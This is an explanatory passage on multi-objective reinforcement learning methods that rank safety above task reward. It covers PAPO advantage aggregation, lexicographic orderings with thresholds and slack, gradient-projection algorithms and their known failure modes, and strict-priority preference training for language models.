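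Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, try to keep the information that a hard gate discards. Their method, PAPO, combines a primary advantage P with an auxiliary advantage A, where α weights the auxiliary goal:

- If P and A have the same sign, the result is P + α × A.
- If they have opposite signs, the result is P × (1 − tanh(α × |A| / |P|)).

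Because tanh is always below 1, an auxiliary gain can shrink the primary advantage towards zero but never reverse it. Suppose an answer has a safety advantage of −0.5 and a helpfulness advantage of 2, with α at 1. Plain addition gives 1.5, so training would make the unsafe answer more common. PAPO gives about −0.0003. A final normalisation step may change the sign of an answer's advantage, but it can't rank an answer that is worse than average on the primary goal above one that is better than average.

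That gives safety priority when comparing answers of above-average safety with those below average, but not when comparing unsafe answers with each other. For example, a mild violation might have a safety advantage of −1 and a helpfulness advantage of −1, while a severe one has −2 and 1. With α at 1, the combined advantage is −2 for the mild violation and about −1.1 for the severe one, so training discourages the mild one more. In a group where every answer is harmful, this could teach a chatbot to prefer the more harmful answers.

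Yuan and colleagues report the best results on the primary goal across several domains and models, with both GRPO and PPO. Their main examples prioritize correctness over short reasoning and task success over sparing tool use. For PPO, they apply the rule to every token, using the outputs of a separate value model for each goal, because the goals can agree over a whole response and still conflict at particular tokens.

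### Ranking safety first

A lexicographic ordering ranks policies the way a dictionary orders words, where second letters matter only if the first letters are the same. For a delivery robot, the policy with fewer collisions ranks higher, and the number of parcels delivered matters only if two policies have exactly the same number of collisions.

Multiplying each objective by its own positive constant leaves this ranking unchanged. For c > 0, c × u is greater than c × v exactly when u is greater than v, and equal exactly when u and v are equal. Rescaling therefore doesn't change the first objective on which two policies differ, or which policy does better on it. So a fivefold increase in the reward per parcel has no effect on how the robot should drive.

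*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates a 1954 theorem by Hausner. Under a strict ordering, adding any multiple of a higher-ranked objective to a lower-ranked one, positive or negative, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For example, if avoiding collisions ranks above task reward, subtracting 100 points of task reward per collision changes nothing, because task reward is compared only between policies with equal collisions.

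A weighted sum can't, in general, reproduce a strict ranking of safety above task reward. If one policy is safer by δ and another earns T more reward, the safer policy scores higher only if the weight on safety exceeds T / δ. A policy that drives fast on one day in a million differs from a careful one by a tiny δ, and smaller differences are always possible, so no finite weight is enough for every pair of policies. A large weight can work when there are only a few fixed policies. For example, if collisions come in whole numbers and returns lie between 0 and 60, any weight above 60 gives the strict ranking, but that weight may no longer be large enough once the robot learns to earn more than 60.

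No single numerical score can reproduce a strict ranking that puts safety first and task reward second when both vary continuously. Suppose some score f did. At each safety level s, a policy with task reward 1 must score higher than one with task reward 0, so there is an interval between f(s, 0) and f(s, 1). The intervals for different safety levels can't overlap, because every policy at the safer level must score higher. Each interval contains a fraction, and these fractions are all different because the intervals don't overlap. But there are more safety levels than fractions, so f can't exist.

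Shakerinava and colleagues identify "Safety First" as the preference that makes a single reward inadequate. Under this preference, any gamble with some chance of disaster, however small, is worse than every gamble with no such chance. This violates the assumption in ordinary utility theory that preferences change smoothly with probabilities. An agent with this preference has to track both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

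Few designers want a strict ranking of safety above task reward. A robot that moves at all has some chance of hitting something, so under such a ranking it should never leave its charging bay. If collisions can't be eliminated, a policy with 0.4999 collisions a day and no deliveries still ranks above one with 0.5 collisions and 60 deliveries.

Measurement noise makes this problem worse. Suppose two policies both have 2 collisions on a quarter of days and none on the rest, and an engineer observes each for 100 days. Their measured averages will be equal in only about 1 in 15 comparisons. In the others, one policy will look safer by chance, and a strict ordering will choose it regardless of how many parcels each policy delivers.

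### Thresholds and slack

Practical versions therefore count nearly equal safety as equal. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed using a threshold for this in 1998. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines the comparison as one that caps each objective except the last at its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 collisions a day, all policies with 0.5 or fewer tie on safety, and the one with the most parcels ranks first.

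A thresholded ranking is the same problem as maximising return under a cost limit if some policy meets the threshold. If none does, for example because even the most careful driving causes 0.7 collisions a day, the constrained problem has no solution, but the solution under the thresholded ranking is to drive as safely as possible.

Wray and colleagues introduced slack in 2015, which sets how far a policy may fall short of the best achievable safety. Tercan and Prabhu use a journey to illustrate how slack differs from a threshold. A threshold requires arrival within 30 minutes, while slack allows a trip up to 20 per cent slower than the fastest possible one. A slack of 0.1 would let the robot whose minimum is 0.7 collisions a day have 0.8. The designer doesn't have to know the minimum in advance, but a robot that can't be made very safe is held to a laxer standard.

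Both versions still protect against growing task rewards. The threshold and the slack are measured in units of cost, so they need adjusting only if the cost changes scale.

### Learning under a strict ranking

Choosing a ranking doesn't determine how to train for it. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give two families of algorithms. The first learns a value for each action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it, separately for safety and for the task. In each situation the agent then chooses in three steps:

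1. Find the action with the highest safety value.
2. Keep every action whose safety value is within a tolerance τ of it.
3. Take the remaining action with the highest task value.

When updating its estimates, the agent may also consider only actions that would survive the second step in the next situation. With a finite number of situations and actions, this method provably reaches the right policy if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than any real difference between the values of two actions. Skalse and colleagues concede that nobody can generally know the smallest such difference beforehand.

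For a larger tolerance τ, the long-run shortfall in safety is provably at most τ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which makes each step count slightly less than the one before. With γ at 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per decision can add up to a loss of 1 over an episode. This accumulation makes slack awkward to use in practice. Wray and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges for suitable slacks, but Tercan and Prabhu note that such slacks are usually too tight to leave the designer much choice.

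If the reward's scale is unknown, Skalse and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance as a proportion of the best value. That wouldn't suit a safety cost whose best value is zero, because the tolerance would also be zero and the ranking would be strict again.

The second family trains a policy directly, and it uses adaptive multipliers. It first improves safety, records the level k that it has reached, and then maximises task reward subject to safety staying above k − τ. An adaptive multiplier λ enforces this requirement. At each moment, the policy follows a weighted sum of the two gradients, with a relative weight on safety of

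β₁ / β₂ + λ

where β₁ and β₂ are the learning rates for safety and the task. The convergence proof requires β₂ to shrink faster than β₁, so this weight eventually grows without bound. That is one way to outlast any fixed scale of reward, though only over a very long run.

The strict ranking sets the goal and the adaptive multiplier is one way of pursuing it, so the two are less distinct than they look. The main difference is that the strict ranking uses a safety limit found during training, while a constrained objective uses one set by the designer. If task rewards suddenly grow fivefold, the multiplier λ still has to rise, and the policy can become less safe in the meantime. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms do not guarantee safety during learning.

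They compared both families with constrained methods in three simulated tasks, running each algorithm ten times:

- In CartSafe, where a cart must raise a pole without leaving a safe region, the value-based algorithm earned the most reward among the safer methods, about as much as agents trained without any safety term. The policy-based ones had lower costs but earned less.
- In GridNav, where an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares and one move in ten goes in a random direction, the value-based algorithm was the safest and earned no reward at all. The policy-based ones were about as safe as Tessler and colleagues' RCPO and earned much more.
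- At a busy road junction, every method caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but several still learned to reach their destination more often.

The GridNav result resembles the case of the robot in its charging bay, since random moves make any route near an unsafe square slightly risky. Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as failing gracefully, because the agents still improved on the second objective. That is worrying for a safety requirement, because an algorithm that can't reduce collisions treats all its options as about equally unsafe and goes on to maximise the task.

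The methods also had different goals, as the lexicographic ones minimised cost while the constrained ones had to keep it within a bound. We would therefore expect the lexicographic methods to have lower cost and less reward even if all the algorithms worked perfectly.

### Failures of thresholded Q-learning

Vamplew and colleagues had already shown that applying a threshold to learned action values can also fail when costs arise before the end of an episode. Suppose the robot is allowed one collision a day and has it before noon. Its action values count only future collisions, so at noon it acts as though it were still allowed one.

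Tercan and Prabhu found a second failure, in a maze where reaching the goal comes first and avoiding bad tiles second. With discounting, the goal is worth less the further away it is. If the threshold equals the full goal reward, only the final move meets it, and until then the agent heads for the goal and ignores the tiles. Without discounting, every move keeps the goal within reach, so all moves meet the threshold and the agent may never arrive. In both cases, a value that depends only on the future does not reliably show whether the whole episode meets its requirement.

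Their own method uses gradients instead of action values. It improves only safety until safety reaches its threshold. It then improves the task, but first removes the part of the task gradient that would reduce safety. Suppose the safety gradient is (0, 1) and the task gradient is (3, −4), so following the task gradient would reduce safety. Removing the harmful part leaves (3, 0). If task rewards grow fivefold, the result is (15, 0), a longer step in the same direction. With a weighted sum, the safety weight needed to prevent the harm would rise from 4 to 20.

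Steps have some length, so a step that is neutral for safety at its start can still end at a less safe point. Tercan and Prabhu therefore let the designer require each step to improve safety slightly. In a test with six objectives, their method found the right solution only with this requirement, and thresholded Q-learning failed.

The results are otherwise modest. On the maze where thresholded Q-learning can't succeed, 4 of 10 runs found a policy that worked at least 90 per cent of the time. On a second maze, where avoiding bad tiles was the first objective, 7 of 10 did. Tercan and Prabhu expect more stable training algorithms to help, and note that noisy gradient estimates may be a weakness. This could be a problem for language models, because their training gradients are also noisy.

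### Strict priority for language models

*SPA* (2025) applies a strict ranking to language models, with harmlessness first and helpfulness second. It treats fully optimising harmlessness before helpfulness as infeasible, so it approximates the ranking through training data. The method builds pairs of a better and a worse answer and fine-tunes the model on them with standard preference-learning algorithms.

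If preference pairs are labelled by harmlessness first, even a tripled helpfulness score can't reverse a label, because the label records only which answer is better. Training probably weakens this strict priority, however. A model has to fit thousands of pairs, and if most of them differ only in helpfulness, they can pull it towards helpful answers in the few cases where the two goals conflict. The share of pairs that involve a real conflict then acts as a safety weight that someone has to choose.
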